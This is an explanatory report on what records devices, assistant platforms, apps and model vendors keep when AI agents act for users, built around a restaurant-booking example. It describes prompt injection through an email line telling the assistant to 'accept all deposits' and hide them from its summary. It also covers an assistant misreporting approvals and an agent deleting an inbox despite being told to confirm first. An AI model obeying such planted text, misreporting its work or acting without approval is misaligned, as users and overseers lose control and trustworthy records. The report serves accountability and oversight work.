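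What users can see is less clear. Google promised in *Android’s Agentic Future* that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which assistants had been active and which apps they had used in the last 24 hours. On August 31, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported a new settings page for agents, but the activity history wasn't out yet. Bonggolto (2026) reported the stable release on November 10 in *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, but it is unclear whether it included the activity history.

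Even if it did, 24 hours is very short. A user who books a table on Monday for Friday would lose the entry before the meal. The dashboard already keeps seven days of ordinary permission use, as Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait* (2024) explains.

Android's nearest equivalent to Apple's PCC report covers data leaving Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the phone that runs some AI features. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026) describes two settings in the beta. "Limited" records a subset of the data for up to three days, and "Detailed" records the full raw data for up to 12 hours. Both stop at 100 MB, and users can download or delete the logs.

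Microsoft has focused on distinguishing the agent's actions from the user's. In Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own Windows account and works in a separate workspace, so a log that includes the account can show whether the agent or the user deleted a file. Microsoft (2025) says IT administrators can observe agents' actions with their usual event-log tools.

Microsoft also wrote that Windows "should" be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log, in which any later change can be detected. This was a design principle, not a finished feature. As of December 2025, the workspace was an experimental preview, off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft's newer monitoring tools are mainly for organisations. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its monitoring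 platform, since May. An office worker's agent may therefore leave a better record than the same person's agent at home.

### What the device misses

All of these logs record only what happens on the device, but cloud agents such as Dots work elsewhere. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) presents cloud PCs for agents as well as people. If a cloud agent books the table through a website, the phone might record only that the assistant's app contacted its company's servers.

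If the booking app is installed on the device, the operating system can log the call to it and perhaps a connection to the booking company's domain, but it still can't log what the company then does on its own servers.

The device also can't record why a model made a choice, because at best it has the prompt and the answer. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that text from an email or web page can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions, and may work as a command. Suppose an email from the restaurant contained the line "accept all deposits". An access log would show that Siri read the email, but the log would look the same if Siri had read it only for the address. With the email's full text, an investigator could find the suspicious line, but still couldn't prove that the model had followed it.

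### Accidental activations, shared devices and lost phones

Google warns that a noise resembling "Hey Google" or an accidental touch can activate Gemini, and that if Gemini responds, it treats the input like a normal activation. A log should include what started the listening and the software's confidence score for the wake phrase. A short audio clip would be better evidence, but it would also preserve the speech of people who never meant to talk to the phone. Apple doesn't store Siri audio unless the user opts in, and Apple (2025) says that capable devices process the audio entirely on the device by default.

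Shared devices make it harder to tell who made a request. Liao's table keeps a separate history for each user account, which helps on a family tablet with several accounts but not when friends pass one phone around. Google (2024) notes that Android users can control how Gemini responds when the device is locked, so an investigator would also need to know the setting at the time of the request.

Keeping the rows in Android's table for longer would take little storage. If each row takes 300 bytes, 100 MB would hold about 333,000 rows, or eleven months of history at 1,000 calls a day. Raw prompts, screenshots and audio take far more space and are the most sensitive records to keep. A phone could reasonably keep the short rows for months and the raw material for days.

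If the log exists only on the phone, losing or resetting the phone means losing the log. Apple could sync App Privacy Reports through iCloud, as it does with Siri conversations, and encrypt them so that only the user could read them. The log would then survive a broken phone, but not deliberate deletion. Anyone who can unlock an iPhone and open its settings, including the person whose request is in dispute, can erase the report by turning it off.

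## What the assistant platform can record

The assistant platform's logs are on its own servers, so turning off a setting on the phone doesn't erase them. The platform also has more to record than the other three companies, because it gathers the information the model needs, receives the model's plan, calls the apps and asks the user for approval.

A language model only produces output. To book a table, it outputs the name of a function in the booking app and the inputs to use, such as the date and the number of people. The platform's software reads this output, decides whether to allow the call, makes it, and passes the app's reply back to the model. The software can log each step, whether or not the model mentions it to the user.

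### Fields for events 3, 5 and 8

A useful record of the platform's own three events in the restaurant request would contain roughly the following:

| Event | Fields |
|---|---|
| 3. The platform sends context to the model | Time; what started the task; the exact text sent, including the platform's own instructions; where each item came from; anything the platform cut to save space; the model and its version |
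| 5. The platform calls the booking app | Time; the function and its full input; the model output behind it; the account used; the result of any check; the approval relied on; the attempt number; the app's full reply |
| 8. The platform looks up "Sam" | Time; the search term; the age of the contacts copy; every match; which matches went to the model; any question to the user and the answer |

Event 3 needs the exact text because platforms add information that wasn't in the request. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how the user likes to work. That memory may change after the booking, and if the log contained only a link to it, an investigator would then find the newer version instead of what the model received.

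Meta's assistant may add information about other people, too. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Such a map could cause the mistake at event 9 if it marked one Sam as a close friend on weak evidence. The model might then choose him even with both Sams in its prompt. The address book would look correct, so an investigator would need the map as it was at the time. They would also need that day's internal instructions, since Meta can change them.

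Keeping all this text could take a lot of space, because platforms typically resend much of the conversation each time they call the model. If a task takes 40 model calls and the average prompt is 100 KB, the prompts come to 4 MB. A platform could avoid most of this repetition by storing each item once and listing which items went into each prompt.

### Blocked attempts and retries

A log of successful calls would leave out much of what an investigator needs. Suppose the full record of event 5 looked like this:

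| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:01:40 | The model requests a booking with "accept deposit" set to yes |
| 18:01:40 | The platform blocks the call because the user hasn't approved a payment |
| 18:01:44 | The model requests the same booking with "accept deposit" set to no |
| 18:01:44 | The platform allows the call and sends it (attempt 1) |
| 18:01:54 | The platform stops waiting for a reply |
| 18:02:00 | The platform sends the same call again (attempt 2) |
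| 18:02:02 | The app replies that it has booked the table |

The first four rows would help the platform in a dispute with the booking company. They show that the platform stopped a call that accepted deposits, and that the calls it sent refused deposits.

The retry might also matter, because the app may have acted on the first call even though its reply went missing. The user could then have two bookings, and the deposit might belong to the one nobody knows about. Software can avoid this by putting the same reference code on both attempts, so that the app recognises the second as a repeat. The log should include the code so that an investigator can tell whether the platform took this precaution.

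### What an approval covers

An entry that contains only the word "approved" isn't much use without the wording the user saw. Suppose the user saw the question "Book a table for four on Friday?" and tapped yes. The booking company could argue that the approval covered the deposit, since many restaurants charge one. If the platform had saved the wording, it could show that the question didn't mention a payment.

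Some approvals also last beyond the action that prompted them. To let a Dot sign in to a website with a saved password, the user approves the login once. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Websites usually set the session length, which can be weeks. The approval record needs to include the website and the expiry time, and each later action on the site should refer to that record.

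An action may also go ahead under a standing rule, without fresh approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" that users can set for their Dots, and a separate check before a Dot acts. Connected apps can involve more controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, lists app permissions, action approvals, the app provider's own access settings and an employer's workspace settings as affecting what ChatGPT can do. If the platform logs that it allowed a call, it should also log which rule, approval or setting allowed it, and what any such rule or setting was at the time.

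According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index on MIT's website, the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, carry on without an answer. A log should therefore record whether the user agreed, refused, didn't reply or was never asked. The last two cases can easily look the same in a log with a single yes-or-no field, and neither amounts to consent.

An instruction in the chat also shouldn't count as an approval step. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had told OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, to "confirm before acting". It started deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

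A screenshot of the chat shows the agent's commands as they ran, so there was a fairly good record of what it did. But the instruction to confirm was just text for the model to take into account. If the software had blocked every deletion until the user tapped to approve it, the emails would have been safer and the log could have recorded whether the user approved.

### Linking each release of data to a request

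The fields above are for reconstructing one incident. Huynh and colleagues wanted platforms to keep a simpler record of who received the user's personal data and why. The big voice platforms' policies require an app to request personal data through the platform each time it uses the data, and not to keep its own copy. The platform can therefore log each request, including the app, the time, the data supplied, and the "intent" the user most recently triggered, meaning what the assistant took the user to want, such as booking a table.

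For the restaurant request, the log might show that the booking app received the user's phone number at 18:02 and that the latest intent was to book a table. If the latest intent had instead been to check the weather, the user would have good reason to ask why a booking app needed the number.

Huynh and colleagues compare this to Apple's App Privacy Report. The intent is a valuable addition because it suggests why the app wanted the data. They argue that the platform would have to offer the feature, because commercial voice assistants give outside developers less access than web browsers do.

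As with Alexa skills, the log can't show where the data goes after it reaches the app. It also wouldn't record an app reusing a stored copy against the rules, because the app wouldn't need to request the data from the platform again.

Huynh and colleagues mention one more exception, an app that asks for personal information in conversation ("What's your phone number?"). In 2023 this was rare, and the major platforms' policies forbade it. It is probably much more common with newer assistants. A booking tool might have a "phone number" input that the model fills in from its context, so the data leaves in an ordinary call without going through a permissions system. To log these releases, the platform would have to recognise personal data in the contents of each call.

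The "most recent intent" is also less reliable when an assistant does several things at once. If a Dot is booking a table and checking an internet bill, the latest intent may belong to the wrong task. The platform controls the calls, so it can fix this by attaching a request number to each one.

Some data releases happen without a user request. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. For these releases, the platform should record the schedule or the Dot's own initiative as the trigger. Recording the user's last request instead would be misleading.

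### What business customers get

OpenAI already gives its largest customers fairly detailed logs. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) introduced a way to retrieve time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and ChatGPT's memories. In December 2025 OpenAI made this part of a new Compliance Logs Platform and added logs of administrators' changes, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent. The platform exports files that each cover a set period, and OpenAI says new events are available within minutes.

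The logs are append-only, meaning the system can add entries but not change existing ones. Customers can also query the current state of their workspace, but after an incident this is a poor substitute for the logs. Suppose an administrator let ChatGPT use a booking app on Monday and withdrew the permission on Wednesday. A query on Thursday would show no permission. A log of administrators' changes should contain both the grant and the withdrawal, so an investigator could see that ChatGPT had permission on Tuesday.

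OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, and a customer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. If an employee's Dot booked the restaurant on November 2 and the finance department queried the deposit on December 4, OpenAI's copy would have expired two days earlier. The company would have to have started the downloads before anyone knew there was a problem. It also has to protect the downloaded files from editing, because the append-only guarantee applies only to OpenAI's copy.

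Many companies collect the logs with another firm's software, which may not support every type of log. OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs on March 5, 2026, and removed the old one on June 5. OpenAI lists 14 partners whose software can collect the other types of log, but it names only Relativity, which makes software for legal investigations, as supporting the new conversation logs. A company that relies on one of the other 13 might therefore have a full record of who signed in but no record of what those users asked ChatGPT to do, unless it also downloads the conversations directly.

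The logs are for the employer's use. Only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, which include chats that an employee has locked with a PIN. An employee trying to prove they never approved a deposit would have to ask the employer for the evidence.

Only the Enterprise and Edu plans include the Compliance Platform. OpenAI also offers Dots on its two Business plans, so a small firm can have an agent that sends email and makes purchases without getting these logs. Large organisations have another option, as OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced that the company was bringing "specialist" Dots, a version for organisations, to Agent 365, Microsoft's monitoring platform.

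Smaller vendors may offer much less. TimelinesAI's *ChatGPT Agents*, a help page from a business messaging service, describes a log that stores the last 1,000 events, including at most the latest 100 replies the agent sent. An agent that sends 200 replies a day would reach that limit in half a day. Limiting a log by number of events makes investigations harder because a busy agent's records disappear sooner.

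The same log records the agent's activations, responses and errors, but doesn't show when the system automatically switched the agent off in a chat, for example because a human colleague had sent a message. To find that out, the customer has to open the chat and read a separate event log. TimelinesAI's help page explains this clearly, but a customer who hadn't read it could easily conclude that the agent was still active and had ignored someone.

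### What individual users can see

A person with a Dot at home gets an activity view and a conversation. In the first week after the launch, Voorhees found a "Recent Activity" screen but couldn't search the conversation. Each user has only one Dot, so everything it does for them ends up in the same long thread, and Voorhees had to scroll back to find things from earlier in the day. To cope, he moved bigger projects into separate Codex threads, which makes the main thread easier to read but splits the history of the Dot's work between several places.

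The earlier ChatGPT agent let users watch more closely. The AI Agent Index describes an activity view, which showed the model's reasoning and actions, and a desktop view, which showed a simplified picture of the windows the agent was using. These views would help a user who was watching at the time, but a simplified picture may leave out the small print about a deposit. A screenshot of the page would be better evidence.

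OpenAI lets users of the ChatGPT agent review, edit, pause and delete their recurring tasks on one page. If the restaurant booking came from a task that repeats every week, the user could see that there and stop the next booking. But the page lists what the agent will do, and a user who edits or deletes a task may lose the easiest way to see the old instructions.

Meta promises a "complete audit trail" for Muse, which goes further than a recent-activity screen. But to investigate the message to the wrong Sam, a user would need the context behind each action as well as the list. The trail would have to include whatever Muse's map of the user's contacts contained about the two Sams. Companies may be reluctant to show users this, because it would also reveal what the assistant has inferred about other people.

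ChatGPT can keep a more detailed history of what the user does than of what it does itself. MacStories describes Computer History, a feature that records which apps the user switches between and what they do in them, without taking screenshots, and writes a short time-stamped summary every ten minutes. In the dispute over the deposit, the summaries might support the user's claim that they were writing a report at 18:02, not tapping "accept" in a booking app. The evidence would be weak, because a ten-minute summary could easily omit a single tap. The user can also delete any entry, so the other side could reasonably ask what any missing entries contained.

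### Why an assistant's own summary is not enough

Most users will probably start by asking the assistant what happened. Its answer may well be right, and is much easier to read than a log. But the model writes the answer afterwards, from whatever is still in its context, and may lack information that the platform's software has.

In the invented log above, the software sent the booking twice. If it handled the retry by itself and gave the model only the final reply, the model would have no information about the first attempt and could honestly report one booking when there were two. During a long task, platforms also often shorten the earlier parts of a conversation to make room, and they might cut the blocked request for a deposit.

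The model can also misreport information it had. It might write "You approved the booking" because most bookings involve an approval, even though the user never saw an approval request. If the user asks why it chose the wrong Sam, it will usually give a plausible reason. But the model writes that reason after the choice, and nobody can tell from it whether the model used the same reason when it chose.

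Someone else may have influenced the summary too. An email with a planted instruction to accept all deposits could also include an instruction to leave them out of the summary. OpenAI warns that its agent is exposed to such attacks, known as prompt injection. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections for Dots reduce this risk but don't remove it. Ordinary logging code doesn't follow instructions in the text it stores, so it would still record the call.

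Even an accurate summary has to leave things out. Huynh and colleagues point out that spoken replies need to be short, so they convey far less than a screen could. "I've booked your table and told Sam" is a good reply to someone who is driving, but it omits details the user would later want to know: which Sam, what the message contained and whether there was a charge.

Software logs can be wrong as well. If the code writes "message sent" before it tries to send the message, the entry will remain even if sending fails. The platform should log the attempt and the result separately and save the assistant's summary with them, because what the assistant told the user may be in dispute. For example, if the assistant said there was no charge, the user had less reason to check.

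With both in one place, the platform could automatically compare each summary with the log and flag any that left out a payment. This would catch a purchase that the assistant made and didn't mention, but not the restaurant deposit if only the booking company recorded it.

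## What apps, tools and websites can record

Even if the platform logs everything it does for the restaurant request, it may have only two entries about the booking app, the call it sent and the reply it received. Events 6 and 7 happen between the call and the reply, on the booking company's own servers.

Many MCP tools work the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions.

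### What only the booking app knows

At event 6, the app contacts the restaurant, possibly through another company's reservation software. In that case, the user's name and phone number go to a firm the user has probably never heard of. Of the four companies, only the booking company can show where it sent the data and what the restaurant replied. The reply could matter a lot, for example if the restaurant had started requiring deposits that morning.

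The user's bank has a record of the deposit at event 7, with the merchant's name, the amount and the date. But that record doesn't show why the booking company thought it could take the money. Surapani and colleagues argue that holding a credential doesn't settle whether a specific action is authorised. For example, a card on file lets the app charge the user whether or not the user agreed to that charge.

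The booking company might give any of several reasons for the charge, and each needs different evidence:

| Reason for the charge | Evidence the app developer would need | Who else might have evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's call accepted deposits | The full call, as the app received it | Assistant platform |
| The user agreed on the app's own screen | The wording on the screen, the time of the tap and the account | Probably nobody |
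| The user accepted the terms when saving the card | The terms as they were on that date, and the acceptance | The user, if they kept a confirmation email |
| The restaurant required a deposit | The restaurant's settings at the time | The restaurant |
| The software made a mistake | The version of the code and the steps it ran | Nobody |

The fourth reason, the restaurant's requirement, would explain the charge but not justify it, because a requirement isn't the user's approval. The second reason, the user's tap, is the hardest for a user to challenge, because the company that took the money also has the only record of it. That record is weak evidence unless the company keeps old versions of its screens, since the screen the user tapped may not have mentioned a deposit.

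The app could also include the reason for a charge in its reply. A reply such as "Booked, $40 deposit charged under the restaurant's policy" would give the platform a copy of the company's explanation from before anyone complained. That explanation would still be only the company's own claim. A signed payment mandate, which is digital proof of what the user agreed to pay, would be stronger evidence.

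### Adding logs by analysing an app's code

Huynh and colleagues doubted that developers could be relied on to log what their apps do with personal data. They called this "a huge undertaking" and thought it unlikely to work across large app stores with many kinds of app. They preferred the platform to do the logging, which is possible only if the platform can read the app's code.

Some phone apps that work with Google Assistant meet this condition. When a developer submits such an app, the platform could use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to trace the user's data through the program. It would find each place where the app sends that data to an outside service and link it to a log event. Huynh and colleagues compare this to type checking, which follows values through a program to catch errors such as multiplying a name by a date.

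Suppose the booking app reads the user's phone number, copies it into a form and sends the form to the booking company's server. The analysis would follow the number through all three steps and attach a log event to the last. Every time the app ran that step, the log would show that the phone number had gone to that server, without the developer having written any logging code.

Huynh and colleagues didn't build this, and it would miss some cases. An app may choose the destination while running, for example from a list it downloads, so the destination isn't in the code the developer submitted. The analysis also covers only the submitted code, which is a bigger problem for the restaurant request. It could show the phone number going to the booking company, but the code that contacts the restaurant and charges the card runs on the booking company's server.

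The platform can't see any of the code in Alexa skills, so developers choose whether to report what they do with data. A platform could make reporting a condition of entry to its store, but it would have little to check the reports against. It could run tests from outside, such as booking a table with a phone number it has never used elsewhere and seeing who calls. This might expose a developer who sells phone numbers, but it wouldn't show whether a particular customer approved a deposit.

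Some developers of MCP tools publish their server's code, so anyone can inspect it and run it on their own computer. Others run the server themselves and show assistants only a list of functions.

### What the Agent Audit scan measured

Agent Audit, a present-day counterpart to this proposal, scans agents' Python code and MCP settings for security weaknesses. Nian and colleagues report that it has 57 detection rules. One of its methods also follows data through code, but it starts with the model's output and checks whether unvalidated text can reach a function that could do damage.

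A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. Tool misuse, in which a tool accepts input from the model without checking it, accounted for 64% of the findings. For example, a booking tool might charge any amount the model supplies. The scanner's validation also covered 18,899 community-made skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills.

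Nian and colleagues acknowledge that none of these figures measures auditability, but they argue that projects with such basic security gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. For example, if agents don't have to prove their identity to each other, a log may name the wrong agent as responsible.

That inference is reasonable but not strong. A tool could check every input and log nothing, or have many security holes and still keep an excellent log of charges. The scanner placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. The six projects are also quite different from consumer apps. They include Generative Agents, which simulates the residents of a small town, and MLAgentBench, which tests whether agents can do machine-learning research.

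A scanner could look for missing records directly. Nian and colleagues describe one that would flag an email skill with no logging where it sends messages, or a database query with no approval step. A count of such gaps across the ClawHub skills would be much better evidence than the 617 findings. That count still wouldn't cover a booking company that keeps its code private.

### How a website can tell an agent from its user

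If an assistant can open a website and click through it as a person would, it doesn't need an app or an MCP tool. The website's operator then has the records that an app developer would otherwise have, but may not realise that an assistant was involved.

A site's records could be misleading when an assistant acts through the user's account. If the assistant logs in with the user's saved password and ticks a box marked "I accept the deposit", the site's log will show the user's account accepting the deposit at 18:02. In a dispute, the booking company's log would look like excellent evidence that the user agreed in person.

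Websites have a few ways to spot an agent:

- Browsers and agents send a name with each request, but a program can send any name it likes.
- Requests from a cloud agent come from a data centre's network address, not a home or mobile one. This doesn't help with an agent that runs on the user's own computer.
- An agent may click unusually fast or fill in a whole form at once. So may a person with a password manager, so the site can only estimate how likely it is that an agent is there.

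A digital signature is more reliable. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing agents' requests, works roughly like this:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software uses the private key to sign the request. The signature covers the name of the site and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid.
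3. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key must have signed the request.

An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same method for shopping agents and distinguishes agents that are browsing from those that are ready to pay.

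For an audit trail, the site would need to save the signature and the public key with its record of the visit, because the company behind the agent may later replace its keys. The signature identifies that company, not the user, and doesn't show what the user approved. A basic signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form, so it could prove that an agent visited the booking page but not that the agent ticked the box, unless the company signed the form's contents as well.

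Signing is harder for an agent that runs in the user's own browser. If the private key came with the browser, someone could extract it and use it to impersonate the agent. The company could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but its servers would then receive a list of the sites the agent visits.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Signatures help only if companies want to identify their agents, and a lawsuit over Comet shows why they might not. Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and it has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser on the user's computer makes the requests to Amazon.

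If a customer later disputed a purchase, Amazon would have the order and the page requests, but these alone might not show whether the customer or the assistant had clicked "buy". Perplexity could log the screenshots its servers received and the instructions they issued.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's Comet browser disguised itself as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, Amazon added a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity bypassed it within 24 hours. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports Perplexity's position that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On that view, an agent doesn't need to identify itself any more than the user does.

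Perplexity also had a commercial reason not to identify Comet, since Amazon could use the identification to block it, as it had done to others. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported that Amazon had added rules against "ChatGPT-User", the agent that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT users. The rules are in robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it. It therefore mainly keeps out agents whose makers name them honestly and respect the request.

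Amazon, too, has commercial reasons as well as transparency for wanting agents to identify themselves. It earns money from advertising to shoppers, and Perplexity said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts, as Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it put in its search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

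In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold and then overturned it on August 4. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that this conclusion depended on the user's browser sending the requests, with no direct communication between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's.

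The ruling is narrow. The court said that it did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not protect an agent that browses from its own company's cloud computers, since those computers do contact the shop directly.

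Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accusation concerns a statement that server evidence allegedly contradicted, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. If the statement was about which machines contacted Amazon, server logs could settle a central question in the case.

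Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and let restaurants decide whether to take part.

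Amazon is probably right that agents should identify themselves, at least for record-keeping. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can record that, which would help a customer who says they never clicked "buy". But an agent's maker has little reason to identify it while shops can use that information to turn it away. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably work better if it also limited the grounds on which shops could refuse them.

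### Why small developers may record less

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, but still managed to block it. A restaurant with a simple booking page probably has no one who could do that, and small app developers have similar trouble keeping records in general.

Storage should be cheap. A tool that handles 500 bookings a day and keeps 4 KB of text about each would need about 730 MB a year. The developer's time costs more, because someone has to find every place where the code sends data or takes money, add logging there, save old versions of the terms, and answer customers who ask for their records. A developer who gives the tool away has little reason to do any of this.

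Logging also takes some skill. A beginner might save every request in full, including passwords and card numbers, which would be worse than having no log. Many small firms use a payments company to avoid handling cards, but that company may record only that the firm requested a charge, not whether the customer approved it.

Developers also record the same things in different ways. One log may give the time of a booking in New York as 18:02 and another as 23:02, because the second uses Coordinated Universal Time. One developer may record a cancellation as a new entry, while another overwrites the original booking. MCP standardises how an assistant calls a tool, but it doesn't standardise the tool's log. It also doesn't require the assistant to send a trace identifier, a code that would let companies match their records of the same request.

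Platforms could do much of this work once for everyone by including logging in the software kits they give developers. The one-line marker that Souza and colleagues used at Oak Ridge suggests that a developer might have to add very little code, but the developer would still have to put it in the right place. A marker on the booking function would record only the request and the reply, which the platform already has. To record the deposit, the developer would also need a marker on the function that charges the card.

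## What the model vendor can record

Most of the evidence the model vendor can record is also available to the platform, whereas the booking company may have the only record of the deposit. The platform writes the prompts for events 4 and 9 and receives the model's answers, so it could keep both without the vendor's help. The vendor's record is still useful as an independent copy and for details the platform can't see.

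| Detail | What the platform may have | What only the vendor can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name it asked for | The exact version that answered |
| Input | The text it sent | The text that reached the model |
| Settings | The ones it chose | The defaults that applied to the rest |
| Safety filters | A refusal or an error message | Which filter acted, and its score |
| Reasoning text | A summary, or nothing | The full text |

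A model's name may not identify its version. OpenAI lists some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but others have no date. A platform that requests an undated model could log the same name before and after an update.

The input can also change after the platform sends it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers context editing, a feature that clears old tool results from long conversations. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that these edits happen in real time. If one of them cleared the contacts lookup before event 9, the model had to choose a Sam without it, even though the platform's log would show that it had sent both names.

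### Why running the request again isn't enough

If nobody kept the model's answer, an investigator might try sending the same prompt again. The second answer could easily be different.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a token with score z at temperature T is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

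Suppose the model has to answer "1" for the right Sam or "2" for the wrong one, and it gives "1" a score of 2 and "2" a score of 1. It picks the wrong Sam about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 12% of the time at 0.5. Rerunning the request once after an error would therefore probably produce the right Sam, making it seem that the model hadn't caused the error.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest score, but the scores vary slightly. Vendors process many customers' requests in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* plots two weeks of fluctuating results from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the prompt "x".

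Such small differences matter most when the model gives its top options similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models are less sensitive to them when the probabilities they assign are close to 0 or 1. A choice between two equally plausible Sams could well be close to 50–50.

The vendor may also have changed the model without announcing it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent updates among the reasons commercial vendors don't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes, and a platform could save it with each answer. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, some systems use specially written code to produce identical outputs. Even with such a system, an investigator would need the original prompt, settings and model version to reproduce an answer.

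Rerunning the request can show how likely a mistake was, but not what the model originally answered. If the model picks the wrong Sam in 30 out of 100 runs, the platform should probably have expected errors like this one.

### How long vendors keep prompts and answers

In the restaurant request, the platform reaches the model through the vendor's API, the interface that vendors offer to other companies' software. The terms below apply to API customers. Vendors have different terms for people who use their own chatbots.

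By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and the results of safety classifiers, programs that look for misuse. OpenAI can keep the logs longer to prevent harm or when the law requires it. For example, a court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs. Some API features also store data for the customer's use. The Responses feature keeps responses for at least 30 days by default, and the Conversations feature keeps them until someone deletes them.

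Platforms can apply to OpenAI for Zero Data Retention (ZDR). If OpenAI approves, it leaves their prompts and responses out of the abuse logs and ignores any instruction to store responses. There are a few exceptions, such as images that may show child sexual abuse.

ZDR doesn't apply to the apps. OpenAI's API can connect directly to MCP servers, and OpenAI states that data sent to those servers is subject to the servers' own retention policies. If the booking app worked this way, OpenAI might keep no record of the call at event 5 while the booking company kept the user's phone number for years. Anthropic's equivalent, the MCP connector, is not eligible for ZDR, so Anthropic keeps data from it under its standard policy.

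Vendors have found zero data retention (ZDR) harder to offer as their models have become more capable. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

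OpenAI proposed a different solution in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under the proposed system, Private Safety Processing, prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system.

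Both systems are meant to catch misuse, but they could also help with disputes, because the platform keeps prompts and answers it might otherwise have discarded. However, the vendor may have no copy to compare with the platform's.

Anthropic's pages on data retention for its other models are harder to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while its developer documentation states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default. A platform would be unwise to rely on Anthropic having a copy. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a policy violation, it can keep the text for up to two years, even under zero data retention (ZDR), and the classifier scores for up to seven.

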